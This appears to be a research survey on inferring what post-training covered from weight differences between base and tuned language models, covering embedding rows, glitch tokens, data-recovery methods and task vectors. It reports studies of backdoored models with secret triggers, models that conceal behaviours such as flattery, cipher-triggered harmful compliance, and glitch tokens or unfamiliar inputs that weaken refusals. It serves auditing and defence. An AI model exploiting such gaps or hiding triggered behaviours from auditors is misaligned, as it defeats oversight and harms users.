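Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes from reinforcement learning had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Altaf shows that this figure is hard to interpret alone, though it seems to suggest that training affects nearly every direction in a matrix about equally. Altaf counted directions with at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one and found that an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had 97% of full rank, while random noise had 99.6%.

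Stable rank gives more weight to the strongest directions. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of the weight change, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

This measure equals 1 when a single direction accounts for the whole change. The same SFT update scored 4.5 times lower than noise. It had a few strong directions, and a long tail of weak ones accounted for the high count.

Rounding can create many of those weak directions. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the entries in the DPO change were exactly zero, and only 13% of its directions were stronger than rounding error alone could produce. For the reinforcement learning change, the figures were 52% and 3%. The nearly full rank of such a small update may therefore be due more to rounding in the file format than to training.

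The shape of an update also reveals little about what the model learned. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on equal amounts of text from instructions, Wikipedia or code, and found almost the same stable rank each time. DPO gave nearly the same value when he swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the examples, which left no consistent preference to learn.

### What an unchanged weight shows about inputs

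When a bf16 weight is unchanged, the total change was usually too small to store. Training could have moved a weight of 0.025 by up to 0.00006 in either direction, perhaps in response to thousands of examples, without changing the stored value. A weight can also stay the same because no training input produced a gradient for it, but this explanation is much less likely because it is rare in a large model. In the fp32 measurements, a single update changed more than 99% of the weights.

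Keeping the fp32 weights would not solve the problem, because almost every weight would then count as changed. Even where a weight is unchanged, the model may process a given input differently, because the neighbouring weights have usually changed.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many feedforward networks, called experts, so an expert that received no training tokens should keep its weights. Hu and colleagues checked the expert tensors in their 30-billion-weight model over ten successive updates and found that 98% changed in every update and only 14 (0.46%) never changed.

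The pattern of changes across many weights is more informative than the number that stayed the same. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on two Wikipedia samples that shared only 1% of their text. The cosine between the two weight changes was 0.080, compared with 0.006 between a Wikipedia run and an instruction-tuning run. Both values are low, but they show that similar training data moves the weights in more similar directions, even when the changes look much the same in size and shape.

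## Do unchanged token embeddings show which tokens training never met?

With untied embeddings, a token's input row receives gradients only when that token appears in the training text, so the rows that post-training left unchanged could serve as a list of the tokens it never included. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually compute the loss only on the reply, but tokens in the user's request also receive gradients because the model attends to them when it predicts the reply. In reinforcement learning, tokens in the answers the model generates during training receive gradients too.

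A token whose embedding row is unchanged was probably absent from post-training, although very small changes can disappear when the software saves the weights. If a row changed direction, its token must have appeared somewhere in post-training. Anyone with the two model files could list the unchanged rows in minutes, without seeing any training data.

A token that appeared only in a maths problem counts as present, so the list includes only tokens missing from all of post-training. If a developer saved checkpoints before and after a particular stage, comparing them gives a list for that stage alone.

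### How to run the comparison

1. Confirm that the base model is the tuned model's true parent, and check in the configuration file whether the embeddings are tied.
2. Match rows by token rather than by row number. Post-training often adds tokens, such as a marker that opens the user's turn, and many matrices have spare rows at the end.
3. Subtract each base row from the matching tuned row and count the entries that changed.
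4. Flag the rows in which every stored entry is the same.
5. Check the result against two control groups: reserved tokens that no text contains, and very common words.

The controls show whether the test works. Common words certainly appeared in post-training, so if their rows are unchanged, the test cannot detect tokens that were present. If the rows of reserved tokens changed, something other than a token's presence in the input is changing rows.

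### Tied and frozen embeddings

Tied embeddings cause exactly that second problem. If eᵥ is the output row for token v and h is the model's final vector at some position, the gradient for that row is

gradient for eᵥ = (pᵥ − yᵥ) h

where pᵥ is the token's predicted probability and yᵥ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other token. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so every row receives a gradient at every position. In a tied model these are also the input rows.

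These gradients can be tiny. A token with a probability of one in a million gets a gradient of one millionth of h, which would barely move its row under plain gradient descent. But Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so a row with consistently tiny gradients can move about as far as the row of a common word. The step shrinks only when the gradients are small compared with Adam's constant ε.

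*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists GPT-2, Gemma and Command R among the models with tied embeddings, and Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo among those without. It also notes that all untrained tokens receive similar updates from the output side, which push their rows away from the model's average output vector. The test could therefore still work in principle for tied models, because a token absent from post-training should move in the same direction as the reserved tokens, though this would be harder to interpret than a row that had not moved.

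Some developers freeze the embedding matrix during post-training. Others train adapters, which are small extra matrices that usually attach to the attention and feedforward layers. Either choice leaves every embedding row unchanged, whatever the training data contained. The common-word control can detect this because the rows for common words will be unchanged too.

### Weight decay and rounding

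Weight decay can change a row whose token never appeared. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, write one step of Adam with weight decay as

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − ηu

where λ is the decay setting and u is Adam's update. For an absent token u is zero, so after T steps the row is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its original value. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay setting of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the row shrinks by 0.1%. A weight stored as 0.421875 would fall to about 0.42145, which bf16 rounds straight back to 0.421875. Rounding to bf16 removes any change smaller than about 0.2%, so the saved row would be identical to the base row.

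In a longer run at the same settings, the first entries in absent tokens' rows would change after about 2,000 steps, and nearly all would have changed after 4,000. An analyst could still recognise an absent token by multiplying its base row by a single shrinkage factor, rounding to bf16 and checking that the result matches the tuned row. The same factor should fit the reserved tokens.

Nakatsuka and Kubo report that OLMo 2 was pretrained without weight decay on its input embedding matrix, which is untied from the output matrix. If post-training also left out this decay, the rows of absent tokens would not move at all. But leaving it out also lets the embeddings grow. In the 1-billion-weight model, the typical size of an entry rose from 0.020 at the start of pretraining to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are further apart at that size, so rounding hides larger updates.

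Rounding could therefore make a token that did appear look absent. This risk is reduced because a row has thousands of entries, and a few are usually close to zero, where bf16 can record very small changes. An entry of 0.0001 can record a change of less than 0.0000003, far smaller than a typical fine-tuning step. Decay shrinks every entry in proportion to its size, so rounding hides it in small entries as well as large ones. A short run with decay alone thus leaves the row identical, while a gradient usually changes at least the smallest entries.

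Adam also moves the rows of rare tokens surprisingly far. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is close to zero for a token that has not appeared before. With common decay rates (0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average squared gradient), a single appearance well into training moves an entry by about 32 times the learning rate in total, mostly over the next 20 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001 this is 0.0003, enough to change most entries of ordinary size, provided the software keeps an fp32 copy of the weights in which the steps can add up. If the decay rate for the average squared gradient is 0.95, as in many large training runs, the total is only about 6 times the learning rate. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate ten times lower, so a single appearance there might change only the smallest entries.

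### Two measurements that look alike

Two measurements from 2026 found that fine-tuning left most of the embedding matrix unchanged, but probably for different reasons.

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, a study of merging models, Khan, R and P (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-weight model that answers multiple-choice questions, on only 2,818 examples. Laya scores each answer option rather than the whole vocabulary, so its embedding matrix receives gradients only from input tokens, as in an untied language model.

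In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) fine-tuned VectraYX-1B for 2,202 steps to teach it to call tools, which means writing structured commands for other programs to run. VectraYX-1B is a Spanish-language security model with 1.1 billion weights and tied embeddings.

| | Laya | VectraYX-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix also scores output tokens | No | Yes |
| Learning rate for the embeddings | 0.000025 | 0.00001 |
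| Embedding entries unchanged | 81% | 97.7% |
| Entries unchanged in other matrices examined | 2–7% | 85–94% |

Although 97.7% of the entries did not change, training changed at least one entry in 99.87% of the 32,768 rows, leaving only about 43 rows fully unchanged. On average, about 47 of the 2,048 entries in a row changed. Santillana first described most rows as barely touched, but withdrew that conclusion after counting by row. Because the embeddings are tied, even the 43 unchanged rows had received gradients.

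Santillana attributes the unchanged entries to rounding. The median entry in this matrix is 0.0359 in size, and at that size half the gap between bf16 numbers is about 0.00012, or twelve times the learning rate. (Santillana gives a figure half as large, which leads to the same conclusion.) The entries that did change were mostly small. The share of unchanged entries is therefore an unreliable measure of which tokens training covered. Checking for whole rows that are unchanged looks more promising, since nearly every row that received gradients had at least one visible change despite heavy rounding.

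The result for Laya is harder to explain by rounding alone. Khan and colleagues say that small updates round away, and this accounts for some of the unchanged entries throughout the model. But 81% of entries stayed the same in the embeddings and only 6–7% in the encoder layers, although both used the same learning rate and number format. A few thousand short texts use only part of a large vocabulary, so absent tokens probably explain much of the gap. The share of unchanged embedding entries was also 80–81% in all 13 fine-tuned models, which trained on largely the same texts.

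Counting the unchanged entries in each row would help test this explanation. If absent tokens are responsible, whole rows should be unchanged, and they should be the same rows in every model trained on the same texts. Rounding would instead scatter the unchanged entries across many rows.

VectraYX-1B also shows that a row can stay almost the same while the model's use of its token changes greatly, so measuring row movement alone can miss a token that training targeted. Fine-tuning raised the share of prompts on which the model produced a well-formed tool call from 10% to 96%. Yet the row for the marker that opens a tool call hardly moved, with a cosine of 0.999996 between the old and new versions, and twenty ordinary rows moved slightly more on average. Santillana concludes that the row was already suitable and that training changed the surrounding layers so that the model produced the marker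 at the right times.

### Tokens that pretraining missed

Researchers have studied gaps in token coverage most closely in pretraining. Developers often build the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever appear in training. People call them glitch tokens when they cause strange behaviour, such as a model failing to repeat a word it has just read.

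Land and Bartolo search for these tokens in a single model's weights, without comparing them to a base model. In models with separate input and output embeddings, they look for input embedding rows with a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If a token never appears in training, its row stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, while other rows grow.

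For tied models they use the output side. They average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved ones, to get a reference vector u. They then measure each row's cosine distance from it:

distance = 1 − (eᵥ · u) / (‖eᵥ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance suggests that training pushed the row in the same direction as the rows of unused tokens. The 2% of tokens that look most suspicious are then tested by prompting the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

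The developers of OLMo publish their training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare these measures with how often each token appeared in the first pass through the data. All the measures correlated strongly with the counts over ten orders of magnitude. When they prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% ranked most suspicious. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary in the models they studied.

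This is good evidence that embedding rows reflect training data, but low norms do not identify every poorly trained token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a distinct group of rows with very small norms, yet some junk tokens from spam websites have larger norms than most ordinary words. The models can translate some of these junk tokens but not others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) notes that OpenAI released only the tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, so outsiders cannot check what post-training did to those rows.

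### Tokens the base model knows but post-training missed

For safety, the more important tokens are those that were learned well in pretraining but were absent from post-training. Pretraining data may contain millions of pages in a language for which post-training data has no examples of refusing requests. The embedding rows for that language's tokens have typical norms, so Land and Bartolo's measures would not flag them. Finding them requires a comparison with the base model.

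None of the measurements above tests this directly. The token counts for OLMo cover pretraining, Laya is not a text-generating language model, and VectraYX-1B has tied embeddings. A direct test would use a model with untied embeddings and public post-training data, count how often each token appears in that data, and check whether the tokens that never appear are the ones with unchanged rows. The Allen Institute's models are good candidates. The AUC would show how well the amount of change in a row separates absent tokens from present ones. Repeating the test for tokens that appear once, ten times or a hundred times would show how often a token must appear before the change in its row is large enough not to be rounded away.

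Miyashita compared base and tuned models, but looked at the output matrix, which scores the next token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions, and Miyashita listed the 20 tokens that scored highest on each of the first 30. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists were the same before and after post-training, and a measure of similarity among the matrix rows for each list's tokens changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, post-training replaced several lists of brackets and punctuation marks with words from languages such as Turkish and Korean.

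Both the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also had lists of vocabulary that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. Miyashita concludes that the problem began in pretraining and that post-training did not remove it. The lists show that the model still groups these words together, but they don't show that the tuned model is more likely to produce them, because a model needs to represent offensive words to recognise them in a request and refuse.

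This method also cannot show which tokens post-training missed, because each direction combines the rows of the whole vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, many of the leading directions after the first have similar strengths, so even a small change to a matrix can mix them and produce quite different lists. The new lists may therefore overstate how much the individual rows changed.

The Gemma result is consistent with the VectraYX-1B result. Miyashita infers that Gemma learned to follow instructions through changes in other parts of the network. If post-training can transform a model's behaviour while hardly altering its embedding and unembedding matrices, then little change in those matrices is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

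### Are unfamiliar tokens less safe?

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that badly learned tokens can weaken refusals. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 12–20% of the vocabulary in the ten models they tested, a far larger share than Land and Bartolo confirmed. Because 15–29% of these tokens fail only the counting task, many of them probably appeared often in training.

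Their repair replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. To test safety, they wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each one. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100.

| Model | Unsafe answers before repair | After repair |
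|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The repair does not alter the text, so the drop must come from how the tokenizer divides it. An earlier method, GlitchEdit, lowered the average to 8.8% by changing the glitch tokens' embedding weights instead. Both results suggest that the way these tokens enter the model causes many of the unsafe answers.

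Tang and colleagues do not report a control with ordinary tokens in the same places. The repaired requests partly serve as one, since they contain the same text in better-learned tokens. But they do not show how often the models answer unsafely when a harmful request contains no odd string. If that rate is close to 6%, the repair removed nearly all the extra risk. If it is much lower, the inserted text itself weakened refusals, regardless of which tokens spelled it.

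The experiment also does not show that safety training missed these tokens. A model that cannot repeat a token may have learned it badly in pretraining, and it may comply because it misreads the request. Tang and colleagues did not compare the tuned models with their bases or check whether the tokens' embedding rows had changed. Their results therefore support screening a vocabulary for tokens that a model handles badly, but they do not show whether a model is less safe on a token that it reads well but that was absent from post-training.

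### Familiar tokens in new combinations

Even a perfect list of absent tokens would miss most of the inputs that safety training did not cover. A request in Welsh consists largely of Latin letters and short fragments that also occur in English, so training may have updated the embeddings of all its tokens without including any Welsh sentences. The absence of a language with its own script is easier to detect if the vocabulary has tokens for its words, but many tokenizers split rare characters into bytes, and different scripts share the same bytes. Unusual formats and elaborate fictional settings can be written entirely in common tokens.

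Training data can't cover every combination of tokens because there are too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion ordered pairs. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data has 2.27 million examples, and if each were 1,000 tokens long, they would contain about 2.3 billion neighbouring pairs, including repeats. Training on them could update every row of the embedding matrix and still miss more than three quarters of the possible pairs. Most of the possible pairs would never occur in sensible text, but requests are much longer than two tokens, and the number of sensible combinations also grows quickly with length.

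The gradients for individual rows do contain information about context. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) used them to estimate which training examples had most influenced a model's prediction on a new text. For each word that a training example and the new text share, the method takes the dot product of the two gradients for that word's row, then adds up the results. On three text classification tasks, removing the examples it identified and retraining changed the predictions 4 to 10 times as much as removing those identified by methods based on the last layer.

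The method could link related texts that shared no ordinary words, because both contained the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The gradient for a start token depends on the rest of the example, so it can differ greatly between a recipe and a threat. Yeh and colleagues could use those differences because they had the training examples and could compute a separate gradient for each.

A weight difference contains only the sum of all these gradients. The row for a common word therefore shows that post-training included the word, but not which other words appeared with it or whether the model was learning to refuse.

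## Can the training data be inferred from the weight difference?

A weight difference adds together the effects of every post-training example. If an analyst could recover the examples from this sum, they could easily find what safety training missed by noting which languages, formats and topics never appear. Researchers have recovered substitute texts, rough proportions of different kinds of data, and short descriptions of what a model learned. These results all concern what training contained, and showing what it left out is much harder.

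### Finding texts that move the weights the same way

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SELECT, a method that searches a public collection for texts that would have moved the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's. It needs both sets of weights but none of the real training data.

1. The tuned model labels every candidate text. If it is a news classifier, for example, it assigns each text a news category. These labels make it possible to compute a loss.
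2. The analyst mixes the base and tuned weights in several proportions, as stand-ins for the checkpoints that the developer never released.
3. For each candidate, the software computes the gradient of the last layer's weights at each of these mixtures. It then compresses the gradient to 4,096 numbers in a way that roughly preserves dot products.
4. The software picks texts one at a time so that their combined update points along the weight difference.

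The basic score for a single text x is

alignment(x) = u(x) · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

where u(x) is the update that training on x would make, which is the negative of the gradient. Simply taking the highest-scoring texts works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, texts chosen this way produced a classifier with 48% accuracy, worse than random texts. SELECT avoids this by taking account of the texts it has already picked.

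To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on those alone. The table shows the accuracy of the new models.

| Dataset | Random passages | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
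| IMDB (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

They also tested SELECT on Llama-3.2-3B after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The texts SELECT chose gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the true data. A much simpler rule, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity, gave 2.76. On the 1-billion-weight version, this rule almost matched SELECT, at 2.63 against 2.61.

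These results are good for building a substitute training set but much less useful for finding gaps, because the selected texts need not resemble the real ones. In the Llama-3.2-3B test, the vocabulary overlap with the true data was 85.0% for SELECT and 85.1% for random texts. The distance in meaning was also nearly the same, at 1.329 and 1.331. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the candidate collection already being very similar to the true data. In a separate check, replacing selected texts with true examples raised the overlap to 100% and lowered the distance to 0.685, which shows that the measures can detect real recovery.

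In the AG News test, all the candidates were Wikipedia passages, so the selected set could not contain any articles from the real training data. An analyst who treated that set as a record of training would conclude that the model had been trained on encyclopedia entries and not on news.

The choice of candidates also affects how well the method works. Accuracy on AG News was 82% when the candidates came from AG News and 36% when they were film reviews. The optimizer matters too, as expected from the earlier discussion of Adam and weight decay. In a test with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, perplexity was 1.97 when the target model was trained with plain gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam, and 2.44 with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step.

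### Estimating the mixture of data

It would help an analyst to know what share of the examples concerned safety and whether any were in Welsh, and the analyst may not need the individual texts. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) estimates such proportions from the weights.

The analyst supplies a list of domains (kinds of data) and sample texts from each. Like SELECT, WARP mixes the base and tuned weights. It does this at 15 points between the two models and measures how well the weight update from each text aligns with the remaining weight change needed to reach the tuned model. It averages the results by domain, then converts the averages into shares that add up to one, using either a softmax or a small neural network trained on other models whose data mixtures are known.

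Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 small, two small, older models, using four datasets. They treated each class in a dataset as a domain, giving 3 to 10 domains per dataset, and fine-tuned each model on 40 known mixtures per dataset. The best version of WARP misestimated a domain's share by an average of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, or about 5 and 10 percentage points. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 0.154. Much of this accuracy came from the small network. With the softmax alone, the error for BERT was 0.086, worse than the 0.063 from a simpler method that counts the sample texts whose loss fell during fine-tuning.

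An error of 10 percentage points is too large for finding gaps in safety training. Safety examples made up only 4% of the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Think, and the share in any one language or format would be far smaller. WARP also cannot show that a domain was absent, because both versions end with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero. The analyst has to name the domains in advance, so WARP would miss a gap in a domain that nobody thought to include. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on large models that go through several stages of post-training.

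### The strongest directions in the difference

Other methods look for patterns in the weight difference without a list of candidate texts. Singular value decomposition, which earlier described the principal directions of a weight matrix, also applies to the change in one:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an activation a, each term adds σ (v · a) times its output direction u to the layer's output. The first few terms usually account for most of the change.

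In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue that these leading directions correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. In every layer, they take the 20 strongest output directions from the last attention matrix and another 20 from the last feedforward matrix. As the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They record the range of values seen in ordinary conversations and flag any input that produces a value outside it.

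They tested this on models with known hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, meaning a secret trigger phrase made the model comply with harmful requests. Others had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove a topic or suppress harmful content. The table gives the share of relevant conversations that the software flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| Models | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
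|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with small adapters (5 trigger types) | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors added by training all weights (3 trigger types) | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Backdoors added during reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content generally | 95% | 0.9% |

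Zhong and Raghunathan also examined ordinary instruction-tuned models by reading the conversations that produced the most extreme values. For OLMo 7B, many were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations and 0.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's, although both models had processed the same chats. They traced these requests to one source in OLMo's public training data. The word appeared in about 0.1% of the training examples, so a topic can stand out in the weight difference even if it makes up little of the data.

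This is good evidence that the weight difference can reveal some of what training added. But Zhong and Raghunathan note that the method finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations it monitors, so it misses the backdoor if nobody types the trigger phrase.

Some researchers translate the weight change directly into words, which avoids running conversations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) ranks candidate words by how strongly a model's weight change points along the base model's representation of each word. For 14 of 15 models trained to have a hidden favourite colour, the right colour ranked first, even though the preference did not show in images made with those models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) condenses a weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most, which a language model then reviews.

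Such readings are easy to overinterpret. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) translated the strongest directions of three models trained to play a text-based game. For every model, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one layer and direction, so a word's best rank showed little about any one model. A few strong directions also don't prove that a weight difference came from fine-tuning. When Altaf subtracted one OLMo 2 checkpoint from another that was not its parent, the stable rank of the difference was 4.4 times lower than for random noise, close to the value for a fine-tuning update.

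### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about its own weight difference. In the paper's method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), the researchers fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each with a known change. They then train a single adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, makes the copy correctly describe its own change. They also attach the adapter to copies that were not used to train it.

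In the first test, each copy had a hidden interest in one topic, such as basketball, which it mentioned only if the user's message began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76, while asking the copies directly without the adapter averaged 1.21. DIT still scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code.

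In the second test, each copy was trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce a headline that none of the stories contained. Its average score was 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

The method failed outside the task it was trained for. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news headlines, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Performance on hidden topics also dropped when fine-tuning had changed all of the model's weights instead of a small adapter.

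A third failure matters more for finding blind spots. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the code that triggered the hidden behaviour, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that a model can name a topic by producing some of the behaviour it learned, but to name the code it has to work backwards from a circuit that recognises the code. A blind spot is a set of inputs, so a method for listing blind spots would also have to work backwards to the inputs.

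*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a wider range of behaviours. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models that conceal problems such as excessive flattery, an auditing agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the paper's adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

Their adapter had the same weakness with inputs. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally on plain text. The adapter revealed that seven of the nine complied with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. They point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to write. An auditor would therefore learn that a model complied with harmful requests but not which inputs caused it to.

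The adapter also reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, before adding any behaviour, many of its reports described things from the adapter's own training data. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) tried to prevent this by training its model to report finding nothing when given empty or random weight changes. But even with 100 attempts per weight change, the model produced a correct description for only 2% of new facts and 16% of new behaviours. If a model misses most real changes, the absence of a topic from its reports is very weak evidence that training left the topic out.

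### Does a weak response mark an untrained input?

In principle, these methods could also find texts that training never covered. Candidates would be texts whose updates align poorly with the weight difference, or whose activations barely overlap with its strongest directions.

Low alignment is unreliable because training examples can work against each other. Suppose that a model has only two weights and that training used two texts, A and B. These numbers are invented:

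| Text | In training? | Update u(x) | Alignment with the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| B | Yes | (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.08 |
| C | No | (0, 1) | 0.10 |

The total change is (0.1, 0.1). Text B has the lowest alignment even though it was in the training data, and text C, which was not, aligns as well as A. With millions of examples, any one text contributes very little to the total, so its alignment depends almost entirely on the other examples. A text that the base model already predicted well also scores low, whether or not it was in the training data.

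Overlap with the strongest directions has more support. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing it in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, although they set out to explain why attacks succeed. They built an artificial language in which each input combined a task, such as "design", with a subject, such as "bomb" or "cycle", and they counted some combinations as unsafe. After teaching a small model to follow instructions, they safety-trained it to refuse unsafe combinations and answer safe ones as usual.

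Some task words were deliberately left out of the safety training entirely. Each meant the same as a word that was included, much as a Welsh request can mean the same as an English one. A developer would want to find this kind of gap in coverage.

The researchers then took the weight change from safety training alone and measured the response to each input along its strongest directions:

response in direction i = σᵢ (vᵢ · a)

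Here a is the activation entering the layer at the last token of the request, scaled to length one. Unsafe inputs produced large responses, but successful attacks, including those that used the omitted task words, produced much smaller ones. The omission therefore showed up as a weak response.

Safe inputs also produced a weak response, even though they had been in the safety training data. The model already answered them as the training required, so training had little to change. A weak response could therefore mean either that training missed an input or that it covered the input but had no reason to correct the model's answer. Jain and colleagues analysed only the attacks that succeeded, so their results don't show how often a harmful input with a weak response gets past the model's refusals.

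The measure could still help an analyst rank requests already known to be harmful. If a request in Welsh for a forged prescription produced as weak a response as a request for a recipe, it would be worth testing. But the analyst would first have to write or collect the requests. For most public models, the analyst would also have only the weight difference from all of post-training, and its strongest directions may relate more to maths or formatting than to refusals. Jain and colleagues faced this problem when they used the public base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

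Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA) limits which inputs the weight change can respond to, but a response still does not show whether training included the input. LoRA builds each weight change from two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, so it can respond to only a few input directions, perhaps 16 out of 4,096. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that an input orthogonal to all of them produces no response. However, developers usually start A with random values, so some of these directions come from chance and not from the data.

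### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

One distinctive trace can be enough to show that training included something, but to show that it didn't, an analyst has to rule out every way training could have included it without leaving a visible trace.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, start from a theorem that other researchers had proved about simple two-class neural networks. Under idealised conditions, long training brings the weights to a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples:

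θ = Σᵢ λᵢ × (contribution of example i)

The coefficient λᵢ is zero for any training example that the network classifies with more than the minimum margin. Such an example adds nothing to the sum, so analyzing the final weights through this equation would not recover it.

Refael and colleagues then prove that many different training sets fit the same weights. For instance, an analyst could replace one training example with two others on either side of it, and the equation would still hold. If the real examples do not span the whole input space, there are infinitely many alternatives, some of them arbitrarily far from the real data. An analyst needs outside knowledge of what the data looked like to choose among them. These proofs do not cover language models, but SELECT similarly relies on outside knowledge because its answer depends on the collection of texts it searches.

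*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests whether training included a particular text by comparing two models' predictions at the positions where the tuned model's top guess is wrong. It divides the total rise in the correct tokens' log-probabilities by the total fall. A high ratio suggests that the model memorised the text. A low ratio could mean that training didn't include the text, or that it did but the model didn't memorise it. If the tuned model predicts every token correctly, there are no positions to compare. Safety training can also cover a topic without including the exact text that an analyst tests.

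Even an accurate test of whether training covered an input region can produce a poor list of the regions that training missed. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 regions, of which training covered 980 and missed 20. The test correctly classifies 95% of the covered regions and all of the missed ones. The list of missed regions then contains the 20 that training missed and 49 that it covered, so more than two thirds of the list is wrong.

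The SELECT, WARP, *Watch the Weights* and DIT studies did not measure how well a low score or a missing description identifies data that training left out. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Jain and colleagues at a realistic scale with Olmo 3, whose post-training data is public. They would remove one language or type of request from the safety examples, retrain the model, and check whether harmful requests of that kind produce weaker responses than harmful requests that remained in the data. They would also need to test harmless requests from the training data, to see how often a weak response only means that the model had nothing to learn.

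## What do task vectors show about where safety training took hold?

A weight difference is hard to read as a record of training data, but researchers can add it to a model, subtract it or scale it, and test how the model's behaviour changes. A weight difference used this way is called a task vector. By adding all or part of a task vector to another model, researchers can test which weight changes produce a behaviour and whether that behaviour carries over to inputs not included in training.

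### Adding, scaling and subtracting weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors. They write the weight difference as τ and add a multiple of it to a model's weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

The scale λ controls how far the weights move. Adding τ to the base model with λ = 1 gives the tuned model, λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

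Suppose a base model has three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), and training on French changes them to (0.53, −0.20, 0.06). The French task vector is then (0.03, 0, −0.04). Suppose also that training the same base model on maths gives the task vector (−0.01, 0.02, 0).

| Operation on the base model | Change | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add French | (0.03, 0, −0.04) | (0.53, −0.20, 0.06) |
| Add half of French | (0.015, 0, −0.02) | (0.515, −0.20, 0.08) |
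| Subtract French | (−0.03, 0, 0.04) | (0.47, −0.20, 0.14) |
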